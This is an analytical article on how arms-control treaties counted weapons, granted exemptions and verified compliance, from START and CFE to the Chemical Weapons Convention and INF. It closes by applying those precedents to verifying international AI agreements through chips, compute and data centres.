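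The United States never ratified SALT II, though it and the Soviet Union said they would respect its limits. President Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986, citing Soviet violations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The next treaty, START I, developed counting by type much further.

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that a "warhead" in these limits is a "unit of account", not a physical object. The treaty calls the physical object on a missile a re-entry vehicle. The parties never defined "strategic offensive arms", a term in the treaty's title. Instead, they listed the types of weapon they meant and wrote definitions that would also cover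 modernized replacements.

The two countries agreed on a number of warheads for each existing type of missile and wrote it into a shared database. Every missile of that type then counted as carrying that many warheads. A deployed launcher counted as containing a missile even if the owner had taken the missile out, so neither side could reduce its total by claiming that some silos were empty.

A missile type invented later could not be in the database. Its number would be the most re-entry vehicles with which anyone had flight-tested it. The test crew could not keep that number down by going through the motions of releasing a warhead without letting one go, because each such procedure counted as a release. The owner could still try to keep it down by testing a powerful missile with only one or two warheads. To prevent this, the treaty set a minimum for most new designs:

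minimum warheads = 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested, rounded down

The government commentary gives the example of a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a lightest tested re-entry vehicle of 100 kilograms. Forty percent of 1,100 is 440, and dividing by 100 gives 4.4, so the missile counts as having at least four warheads even if every test used two. Modern missiles devote about half their throw-weight to re-entry vehicles, but the Soviet Union insisted on 40 percent because some of its designs were less efficient, and a higher figure might have counted warheads those missiles could not carry.

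A country could lower the number of warheads counted for an existing missile type, within limits, but relabelling was not enough. If it removed more than two warheads from each missile, it also had to destroy the platforms that held the warheads and fit new platforms. This made it slower and more expensive to put the warheads back.

### One hundred bombers, counted four ways

The rules for bombers were much more generous. Under the US State Department's text of START I, each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads. Each additional one counted as the number of those missiles its type and variant was equipped to carry. Each Soviet bomber of this kind counted as eight warheads, up to 180 aircraft. A bomber that carried other nuclear weapons, such as bombs, counted as one.

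New START changed the counting rule for missiles but continued to undercount bomber weapons. Under the treaty's text, hosted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the count for each deployed missile was the number of re-entry vehicles actually on it, while each deployed nuclear bomber counted as one warhead. The treaty allowed 1,550 warheads and expired in February 2026.

Suppose the United States has 100 bombers, each equipped to carry 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles, the maximum START I allowed on an American bomber.

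| Method | Calculation | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Full load | 100 × 20 | 2,000 |
| START I | 100 × 10 | 1,000 |
| New START | 100 × 1 | 100 |
| Load on an ordinary day | 100 × 0 | 0 |

The aircraft's full load would by itself exceed New START's limit for the whole country. Under the treaty's counting rule, the aircraft count as only 100 warheads, about 6 percent of the limit, which leaves room for 1,450 warheads on missiles. Under START I, they count as 1,000 warheads, a sixth of the 6,000 allowed. If they carried bombs instead of long-range cruise missiles, they would count as 100 under START I too.

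With 200 bombers, START I's higher rate for aircraft beyond the first 150 applies. The first 150 count as 1,500 warheads, and the other 50 count at their full load of 20 each, or 1,000. The total is 2,500 warheads, compared with a real capacity of 4,000. Under New START, the 200 bombers count as 200 warheads.

The table needs its last row because "actual load" is ambiguous. The Federation of American Scientists notes that American bombers don't normally carry nuclear weapons. The weapons are kept in storage, and crews would load them in a crisis. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation makes the same point in *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010). New START counts too many warheads if "deployed" means only weapons on aircraft, but too few if it also includes weapons stored at an active bomber base.

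### Why negotiators accepted false numbers

The treaty counted a B-52 as one warhead, though none of the negotiators believed it carried only one. According to Kristensen (2010), a nuclear weapons analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, American officials had wanted to count the real number of bomber weapons, but Russia refused to let inspectors into the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. Without that access, a limit on real numbers would have rested on each country's word. Each side could count the other's bombers by satellite, so it could check most of a claim to have, say, 60 of them.

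The difficulty of inspection explains why the number was arbitrary, but not why it was so low. Kristensen asks why the parties counted each bomber as one warhead when START I had counted American cruise-missile bombers as ten, or when they could have used a typical load of about twelve. One reason is that the United States had long wanted lenient treatment for bombers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that bombers take hours to reach their targets and can be called back, which makes them less suited to a surprise attack than missiles. Undercounting bomber weapons encouraged both sides to keep more of their weapons on bombers.

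A false number is also easier to accept when it favours both sides by about the same amount. Under START I, each of up to 150 American bombers could carry 20 missiles but count as 10 warheads, so up to 1,500 warheads could go uncounted. Each of up to 180 Soviet bombers could carry 16 missiles but count as 8 warheads, so up to 1,440 could go uncounted. The government commentary calls the two totals roughly comparable. The balance was less even in 2010, when Kristensen estimated that the New START rule would leave uncounted about 450 of the American warheads then deployed and 860 of the Russian ones.

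Christopher Ford, a former US arms control official, was less worried about the rule for counting bombers than about how the White House described the treaty. In *The "New START" Agreement* (Ford, 2010), he calculated that the 60 American nuclear bombers could carry 1,136 weapons while counting as 60 warheads. If the United States had put one warhead on each of its 450 land-based and 336 submarine-based missiles and filled every bomber, it would have had 1,922 warheads ready for use, but the treaty would have counted 846. Ford still thought the treaty acceptable because he valued information about the other side's forces more than lower limits.

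The rule affected which weapons each country had reason to build and where it had reason to deploy them. Each warhead added to a missile counted toward the limit of 1,550, but cruise missiles added to a bomber did not. Kristensen noted that countries could use the room this saved for warheads on fast ballistic missiles, because the treaty had no separate limit for them. That partly undermined the argument for favouring slower weapons.

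The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which came between START I and New START, had instead encouraged the United States to move weapons away from bomber bases. For that treaty, the United States counted bomber weapons only if they were loaded on bombers or stored at their bases. Over the following years, Kristensen writes, it moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from those bases to central storage, where they no longer counted. This didn't eliminate the weapons, but it at least made them slower to use. Once New START counted each bomber as one, moving weapons away from a base no longer reduced the total.

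## What did treaties exempt, and how were the exemptions used?

An exemption excludes an item from the count entirely, whereas a counting rule sets how much it counts. The naval treaties' exemptions for small carriers and 600-ton warships had influenced what Japan built, so later negotiators knew that countries tend to use exemptions. They still included them, sometimes because a country would otherwise have refused to sign, and sometimes because a complete ban would have covered things nobody wanted to ban, such as tanks in museums.

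### Tanks that joined the navy

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990), or CFE treaty, limited the heavy weapons that NATO and the Warsaw Pact could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each alliance could have up to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, and set numbers of combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Every such weapon counted toward these limits unless it fell under one of seven exemptions. Six covered weapons that were still being manufactured, used only for research and development, held in historical collections, awaiting disposal, awaiting export, or passing through the area. The seventh covered armoured vehicles and some helicopters belonging to organizations that handle internal security in peacetime.

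The negotiators added two protections against abuse. A country's use of an exemption had to match its "normal practices". If a country reported an unusually high number of exempt weapons in more than two successive years, the other parties could ask it to explain.

None of the seven exemptions depended on whether a weapon belonged to an army or a navy. But when the governments exchanged figures just before signing, the Soviet Union left out 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery held by its naval infantry and coastal defence forces. Its high command had moved three army divisions to the naval infantry and created the coastal defence forces as a new kind of naval unit, but the tanks were unchanged and still on land. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991), Moscow argued that all naval forces were outside the treaty's limits.

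The Soviet Union also left out 1,701 armoured personnel carriers that belonged to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated its land-based nuclear missiles. In all, almost 5,500 weapons were in dispute. The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet reading, and many suspended ratification.

They settled the dispute in June 1991 without agreeing on what the treaty meant. A US government commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, explains that the dispute could be settled only if neither Washington nor Moscow had to give up its interpretation. The Soviet Union therefore made a legally binding promise outside the treaty. Its naval units could keep up to their existing number of weapons, but it would cut an equal number from its other forces. With an overall limit of 13,150 tanks and 933 in naval units, for example, it could have 12,217 elsewhere. The drafters invented the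 phrase weapons "in the Treaty-limited categories" to refer to the naval tanks without saying whether the treaty limited them.

Under the settlement, the Soviet Union had to destroy or convert half of the 933 tanks inside the treaty area, and its negotiators agreed to round up to 467 after American lawyers pointed out that half was 466.5. The settlement also let the Soviet Union turn 753 armoured personnel carriers into exempt "look-alikes" by removing the seats on one side and welding in ammunition racks, which left room for fewer soldiers.

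The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) placed the rocket forces' 1,701 vehicles under the internal-security exemption, so nearly a third of the disputed weapons stayed outside the treaty's limits. In return, the rocket forces could have no other weapons of the kinds the treaty limited. To prevent a repeat, the statement added that all such weapons based on land would count toward the limits "irrespective of assignment" unless a text specifically excluded them.

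Inspection remained weaker for the naval units. As *Inspections and Verification* explains, these units didn't increase the number of inspections a country had to accept, and the country could refuse an inspection of them. The other parties could request challenge inspections, and in April 1994 an American team carried one out at Arkhangelsk, in an area that contained coastal defence forces.

In *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, Lunev, a former colonel in Soviet military intelligence, claims that the Soviet military moved the disputed divisions to the Interior Ministry, where thousands of tanks, guns and other weapons became exempt. But the treaty's internal-security exemption covers only armoured vehicles and some helicopters, not tanks or artillery, so the ministry's tanks should still have counted.

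Many more weapons were exempt because of their location. Before the treaty was ready to sign, the Soviet Union legally moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the treaty area. American officials had told the Senate committee to expect the Soviet Union to destroy some 100,000 pieces of equipment, but the treaty required cuts of only about 23,000. Moscow made a separate political promise to eliminate at least 14,500 of the weapons it had moved. Russia later said it could not meet the 1995 deadline, and the other parties gave it until 2000.

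### Chemicals with a permitted purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and counts every toxic chemical as one unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Under this rule, called the general-purpose criterion, a water company may store tonnes of chlorine, but chlorine that an army puts in a bomb is a chemical weapon.

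Governments could hardly have agreed to the convention without such an exemption, because modern industry depends on toxic chemicals. The condition about quantity makes the exemption harder to abuse. A laboratory that tests gas masks needs only a little nerve agent, so it could not credibly claim to need several tonnes. The convention also sets a fixed limit of one tonne per country for the most dangerous listed chemicals.

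Somebody has to judge what the holder of a chemical intends, and inspectors can't do that for every drum in every factory. The convention therefore has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what countries must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and contains the most toxic chemicals known to have been used as weapons, and some of their ingredients.

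Schedule 1 did not include the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet scientists had reportedly developed. In March 2018 somebody used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. A second poisoning nearby in June killed a woman. The general-purpose criterion already banned using the agent as a weapon, but routine declarations and inspections did not cover it because it was not on a schedule.

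*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes how governments updated the list. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two families of chemicals, each defined by a common structure with variable parts. The families covered about 300 billion possible molecules, not counting those with ring-shaped side groups. Russia objected that such broad families might include chemicals that were not very toxic. It proposed narrower versions of the two families, covering seven molecules, and added three other groups. In November 2019, after Russia had dropped one of its groups, the convention's members adopted both proposals. According to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*, this was the first change to the convention, and it took effect on 7 June 2020.

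That August, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok agent that was still not on the list. Its structure combined features of one of the new families with those of another new entry, which named only a single molecule. If that entry had covered a family instead, it might have included the agent. Kelle concludes that no list, however long, will ever be complete.

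The general-purpose criterion did cover the new agent, but this had little practical effect. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other countries used the convention's procedures to ask Russia for an explanation. Russia replied with a long set of documents that didn't answer their questions and accused several of the countries of misusing the convention. A list would not have forced an answer either, but with one, inspectors know which chemicals to look for before anyone is poisoned.

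### A "peaceful" explosion and submarine fuel

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but the agreements did not define "peaceful". In May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the reactor, and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion.

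Peaceful nuclear explosions were more respectable in 1974 than they sound now. The United States and the Soviet Union had experimented with them for digging and for extracting gas, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised its members a share in the benefits. But a device that could dig a canal could also destroy a city, so the treaty banned members without nuclear weapons from making "other nuclear explosive devices" too. India had not joined the treaty. Canada had warned India in 1971 that an explosion would make it reconsider their nuclear cooperation, but India did not accept Canada's view of what their agreement prohibited. Similarly, the Soviet Union did not accept the United States' 1972 statement about heavy missiles.

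Leaving the word undefined had made it easier to sell a reactor, but it had also helped another country build a bomb. Raja Ramanna, who had led the Indian project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and began to require buyers to promise not to make any nuclear explosive, whatever its stated purpose. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also bans peaceful explosions, though it has not entered into force.

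Nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, have another exemption based on declared use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans most of its members from making nuclear explosives but allows some military uses of nuclear energy. Some countries, including Italy and the Netherlands, wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships, so the standard safeguards agreement lets a country remove nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel.

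A country that uses this exemption must make an arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and tell it the total quantity and composition of the material. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. This is risky because some naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium, which could also be used in a bomb, and inspectors would lose sight of it for years. No country had used the exemption by September 2021, when Australia announced plans for nuclear-powered submarines. Australia said that it would receive the fuel in sealed reactors and would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. These promises by Australia and its suppliers reduce the risk, but the exemption doesn't require them.

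### Five conditions for a cluster munition

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. Many of these fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans them but leaves some weapons that release several explosives outside its definition. To qualify, a weapon must meet all five of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
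- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each can detect and engage a single target.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

Requiring all five conditions matters because any one would be easy to satisfy alone. For example, a manufacturer could add a self-destruction mechanism to an old design that still scattered hundreds of bomblets. Negotiators had reason to distrust such mechanisms after the 2006 war in Lebanon, where clearance teams found many unexploded M85 bomblets, a type that had one. The final wording allowed European countries to keep artillery shells that release two target-seeking submunitions, such as the German SMArt 155, but did not exempt the American CBU-105, which releases 40 target-seeking warheads.

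A designer can still change a weapon to fit the exemption, but the result must have only a few heavy, guided submunitions, which is roughly what the negotiators were willing to permit. The designers of the Mogami class, by contrast, met a limit on guns while preparing the ships for larger ones. The exemption's five conditions cover the weapon's design and equipment but set no maximum failure rate in actual use, so a munition with unreliable electronics could qualify. The exemption didn't persuade the United States, Russia or China to join the treaty.

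Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, argue that arms control works best when its rules are clear and simple, such as "no gas". By that measure, having five conditions is a disadvantage, but an engineer can check most of them by taking the weapon apart, which is easier than judging what its owner intends.

### When a drone stops being a missile

Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement begun in 1987, exporting countries coordinate their controls on missiles. Its strictest category covers rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometres. Members agreed to a "strong presumption" that they would refuse to export anything in this category. They left out aircraft with a pilot on board, even though a fighter jet can carry a nuclear bomb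 much farther than 300 kilometres.

Large drones later made this distinction awkward. The American MQ-9 Reaper is meant to return, unlike a missile, but it belongs in the strictest category because it can carry about 1,700 kilograms and easily passes the distance threshold. American manufacturers complained that they were losing sales to China, which is not a member. The United States proposed looser treatment for slower drones, but the regime changes its rules by consensus and the members did not agree.

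In July 2020 the United States made the change for its own exports, announcing that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as if they belonged to the less restricted category. In September 2025 it went further, saying it would review exports of large drones the way it reviews exports of crewed military aircraft. Neither decision altered the regime's thresholds, and the Reaper still exceeded both. Since each member issues its own export licences, the United States needed no one's permission to stop applying the presumption to its own drones. Other members can now apply the same reasoning to their own drones, and the regime has no court that could overrule them.

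### The same exemptions for AI

AI law already includes several of these exemptions. The EU's AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes and models developed solely for scientific research, and it relaxes some duties for openly released models. Rules that apply only when a company puts a model on the market can also leave out models that it uses only internally.

A military exemption that depends on which organization owns the system resembles the Soviet claim about naval tanks. Such an exemption is easier to exploit with software, because a developer can give one copy of a model to a defence ministry and sell another to the public, while a tank can't serve in the army and the navy at once. The phrase "irrespective of assignment" would keep the second copy covered. Removing the military exemption altogether is less realistic. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military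 uses of AI is probably infeasible, but that limits on particular uses may be possible.

Research exemptions depend on purpose, as the chemical convention does, and they need a similar condition on quantity. The whaling exemption that Japan used had no such condition, because each government could decide for itself how many whales to kill for research. For an AI model, the number of outside users might serve as a check, since a developer could not easily claim that a system with a million paying customers existed only for research.

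An exemption for open-source models depends on technical and legal features, such as whether anyone can download the model and under what licence. These are about as easy to check as the number of submunitions in a shell. But the conditions for exempting cluster munitions were supposed to make the exempt weapons less dangerous, whereas publishing a model doesn't reduce its capabilities. Publishing is also hard to reverse, because the developer can't recall the copies.

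Exempting AI models that developers use only internally has two treaty precedents. The CFE treaty exempted tanks still in manufacture, which made sense because an unfinished tank can't fight. But a model can do valuable work before its release, as OpenAI's internal model did on the Navier–Stokes equations. The exemption for nuclear submarine fuel is therefore a closer match, because the fuel is in use while inspectors can't see it. That exemption still requires a country to tell the IAEA how much material it has removed from inspection. A comparable rule for AI would let a developer keep an internal model private but require the developer to report the model's existence and the amount of compute used to train it. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, expect the openness countries accept in an AI agreement to depend on how serious they think the risks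 are.

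## How did treaties check a classification and settle disputes over it?

START I counted a bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles as carrying many more warheads than one with only bombs. Aircraft of the same type could carry either, so each country had a reason to describe its cruise-missile bombers as ordinary ones. The U.S. State Department's *Definitions Annex* to the treaty sorts bombers by the weapons they are equipped for or by their purpose. A bomber's purpose isn't visible in a satellite photograph, so the negotiators had to connect each category to something the other side could see.

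Countries can't check a classification without an agreed definition. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited the United States and Russia to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each but didn't define that term. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, each country declared its own number and neither could confirm the other's, even though START inspections were still under way.

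### Bombers that had to look different

SALT II had already required "externally observable differences" between existing bombers that fell under different limits. For new types, the differences also had to relate to function, so a painted stripe would not qualify because it doesn't affect what an aircraft can carry.

START made this a presumption against the owner. If one bomber of a type carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles, all bombers of that type counted as cruise-missile bombers, except those that lacked the equipment and were "distinguishable" from the rest. The differences had to be visible to satellites or, if the other side found the images inconclusive, to inspectors on the ground. Similarly, a new long-range cruise missile with a conventional warhead counted as nuclear unless its owner could show how to tell it apart from a nuclear one.

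Each country demonstrated the differences at exhibitions, where it also had to show the maximum number of cruise missiles each version of a bomber was equipped to carry. Under the inspection rules published by the U.S. State Department, inspectors could view the distinguishing features and take measurements. The parties also agreed to keep nuclear cruise-missile bombers, other nuclear bombers and conventional bombers at separate air bases, so that whatever a bomber looked like, its presence at the wrong base would be evidence of a violation.

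Either country could ask the other to move the bombers at a chosen base into the open for satellites to photograph. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request. The U.S. State Department's treaty text allowed a combined total of seven requests a year for displays of bombers and mobile missiles.

### Inspections and flight-test data

START's shared database also listed where each country kept its weapons, and inspectors compared the entries with what they found. They visited every declared site in the treaty's first months. After that, each side could make up to 15 visits a year to check updated data or suspect sites, and ten more to confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than the database listed for its type.

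Mobile missiles were harder to count because they could be moved or hidden. Each had a serial number that inspectors could use to check whether it was supposed to be there. Monitors outside assembly plants also counted missiles as they left. The United States had no mobile intercontinental missiles in service, but it classed its Peacekeeper missile as a mobile type so that Soviet monitors could watch an American plant too. This was part of its effort to persuade Moscow to accept monitors.

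START counted a new missile's warheads partly by its flight tests, so each side needed reliable information about the other's tests. A missile under test broadcasts measurements, called telemetry, that engineers can use to work out its throw-weight and how many times it manoeuvred to release a warhead. The parties agreed to broadcast these measurements without encryption or jamming and to hand over recordings afterwards. They could still conceal data from up to eleven tests a year, under restrictions meant to stop them from hiding a new type of missile.

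New START no longer limited throw-weight or used flight tests to count warheads, so inspectors did not need telemetry to verify compliance. The United States and Russia still agreed to share telemetry from up to five launches a year, to keep some insight into each other's forces.

START had a commission for disputes, made up of the two parties, which could settle a question only if both agreed. No court or neutral expert could decide for them. A country that was still dissatisfied could change its own forces in response or leave the treaty with six months' notice.

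These methods had a good record of detecting violations. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, which caught the few known attempts at serious violations. Undiscovered violations would not appear in that record. Under earlier systems, international inspectors concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite their visits.

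### A missile tested in two halves

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, both nuclear and conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft remained legal.

The treaty measured range differently for ballistic and cruise missiles. A new ballistic missile's range was the farthest it had flown in a test, but a cruise missile's was the distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel. So a country could not bring a cruise missile under the 500-kilometre line by ending its test flights early, but the other side then had to find out how far the missile could have flown.

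The treaty also had a testing exemption, which let a country launch a naval or air-launched cruise missile from land if it used a fixed launcher at a test site, kept that launcher solely for tests, and made it distinguishable from launchers for ground-based missiles.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said that Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and had then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. On its own, the long flight might have been a permitted test of a naval missile, and the short flight a test of a permitted short-range missile. Together, according to Coats, the tests gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a prohibited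 range.

Russia denied this. For several years its officials said they didn't know which missile the Americans meant. After Washington published the missile's designation in 2017, they acknowledged the missile but said it complied. In January 2019 the Russian military displayed a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow and gave the maximum range as 480 kilometres, ten less than an older model's. American officials stayed away, arguing that a stationary display could not show how far a missile flies. By contrast, START's exhibitions could settle how many missiles a bomber was equipped to carry, because this was visible on the aircraft.

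The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so they could not help either. The United States relied on unpublished intelligence, though its NATO allies endorsed its conclusion. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 but did not settle the dispute.

Russia also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania were prohibited on land. These were Mk 41 launchers, which can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. The United States replied that the Romanian installation could not fire them. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, and sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile from an Mk 41. The Pentagon said the test system differed from the one in Romania, but the test showed that a launcher of that family could fire a cruise missile from land.

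### What "currently consisting of" meant

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. The dispute over the treaty was about its wording, so better inspections would not have resolved it.

The ABM Treaty defined an ABM system as one for countering strategic ballistic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. It banned developing, testing or deploying such systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. A separate agreed statement said that the parties would discuss specific limits on systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, if anyone created them.

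In 1983 President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence that included weapons in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced that the treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on new principles. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, justified this by arguing that "currently consisting of" limited the definition to the technology of 1972. On his reading, the ban on space-based testing didn't apply to lasers, and the agreed statement required discussion only before anyone deployed them.

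Defenders of the traditional reading answered that the definition depended on what a system did, and that the three components were only the examples available in 1972. On that reading, a laser in space that could destroy missiles was an ABM system, and the treaty banned testing it. They thought the agreed statement covered only new technology at fixed sites on land, where the treaty allowed some defences. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, rejected the new reading. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the record and concluded in 1987 that the Nixon administration had presented the traditional reading to the Senate when senators approved the treaty.

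The administration said its reading was legally justified but that it would keep the programme within the traditional reading for the time being. Congress then refused to fund tests that went beyond the traditional reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993. The outcome depended more on American domestic politics than on any procedure in the treaty.

The treaty let countries build defences against aircraft and short-range missiles but forbade them to test these "in an ABM mode", a phrase it didn't define. A confidential understanding of 1978 clarified the phrase somewhat. But by the 1990s the United States wanted better defences against missiles like Iraq's Scuds, and it was still unclear how capable these could be before they counted as ABM systems.

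In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed that a land-, sea- or air-based defence would comply if its interceptors flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second and its test targets flew no faster than 5 kilometres per second and no farther than 3,500 kilometres. The limits on targets left a margin below intercontinental missiles, whose warheads travel at about 7 kilometres per second.

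For faster interceptors, the parties agreed to the same limits on test targets but did not agree on whether the systems complied with the ABM Treaty, so each country would judge its own. They had used numerical limits to settle the easier cases, but the most capable systems remained in dispute. President Clinton never submitted the agreements to the Senate, so they did not take effect, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

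### How many agreements have checks at all

START had unusually many checks. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of arms control agreements since 1817, which was built at Uppsala University in Sweden. The second version contains 128 agreements in six linked datasets, which record details such as the weapons covered and how compliance was checked. In April 2026 the centre gave about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students two days to work with the data, and several teams published their findings.

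*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 40% of the agreements have no oversight at all. It counted self-reporting and consultation as oversight, so the rest don't all have inspections. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in 31 of the 128 agreements (about 24%). Another post from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) gives 33 agreements for the same 99 mechanisms. On either figure, only about a quarter of the agreements have any verification in this stricter sense.

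Most of the agreements that include verification are older. Wan and colleagues count 17 new ones in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. In all these figures, a minor agreement counts as much as START, so they show how often governments included verification in agreements, not what share of the world's weapons anyone inspected.

Governments usually do the checking themselves. Chennery and colleagues found that in agreements between two parties, the parties inspect each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms. International bodies run only 21% of all mechanisms, but they carry out nine of the 13 kinds of challenge inspection, which a country requests when it suspects a violation.

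*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant relationship between the number of verification mechanisms in a treaty and how many signatories failed to ratify it. But the data include only concluded agreements, so they would miss any that governments abandoned because of intrusive checks. In 1963, for instance, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They ended up with a treaty that did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

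Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn that the result may not apply to AI companies because companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with weaker rules.

### Chips, data centres and copied models

Some of the hardware AI developers use resembles what arms inspectors already check. Satellites can photograph a large data centre's power lines and cooling equipment. Governments could give each specialized chip inside a serial number and check where it is, much as START did with mobile missiles.

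A model is a file, so a developer can copy its parameters, also called weights, to another country without removing anything from the original data centre. An inspector also cannot see from the outside what the model can do. START's negotiators could require two bombers to look different, but the same chips look identical to a visitor whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

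Dodge and Hochberg (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that counting and capping AI is a "category error". In the article, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they argue that AI is a general-purpose capability and not a class of weapons. The same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, with no change in any inventory. Countries compete over computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, which they say are all unsuited to inspections or ceilings. They also expect China to sign an agreement and cheat. According to a footnote, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing the category-error argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

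Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny chips and chipmaking equipment to its rivals instead. This policy also depends on knowing where chips go. They cite a Singapore fraud case over servers containing restricted chips, and Chinese organizations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. If governments can't keep track of chips, some will get past export controls too. Unlike a treaty, export controls don't need China's consent, but they don't give inspectors access to Chinese data centres, as a treaty could.

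Researchers who work on AI verification mostly propose checking the chips and what they compute rather than counting models. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a way to do this without revealing secrets. Inspectors would first examine the hardware in a data centre and then monitor it for tampering. While the chips ran, the system would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that tie the developer to specific data and code without revealing them. The developer would later send the data and code to a neutral data centre that both governments had built and secured. Computers there would check that these matched the commitments, test whether the work had followed the rules, and report only the result.

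Some leading chips already have features that could produce such commitments, and new devices attached to a data centre's network might do the same. Harack and colleagues say governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations but could within about five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, because armed forces would be reluctant to expose the devices that run it. The five-year figure is a forecast, since nobody has yet run the complete scheme between rival governments.

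Baker argues from the history of nuclear arms control that verifying AI agreements is worth trying. Washington and Moscow once told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, which was at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. All the strongest nuclear verification systems developed from weaker ones. Baker's argument applies only to training on large numbers of specialized chips, and it depends on governments first developing secure and affordable ways to inspect those chips.

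Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more doubtful, even about an agreement that only required the United States and China to declare large training runs. Records of chip use could reveal how a laboratory works or how quickly a country can mobilize its computers. A government that feared this would restrict access. The other government would then be less sure that the first was complying, and would ask for more access. Better analysis of the data might not help, because it would also reveal more secrets.

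Daley accepts that governments can monitor training compute for now, but does not accept it as a permanent proxy for capability. More efficient training can produce a stronger model with the same number of operations, and a model can gain abilities by reasoning for longer after training. An inspector could therefore confirm that a training run stayed below the agreed limit even though the model is more capable than the negotiators intended to allow.

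The category-error objection is therefore strongest against a treaty that limits capability directly, and weaker against one that limits large computations or requires reports on them. The second kind of treaty would still have to deal with copying, because someone who steals a finished model needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it. Harack and colleagues also note that the best consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialized ones. For this reason, Daley wants monitoring during training, with penalties agreed in advance. The United States spent years arguing with Russia about the 9M729, and a government that took as long over a prohibited model would probably be too late to stop its spread.

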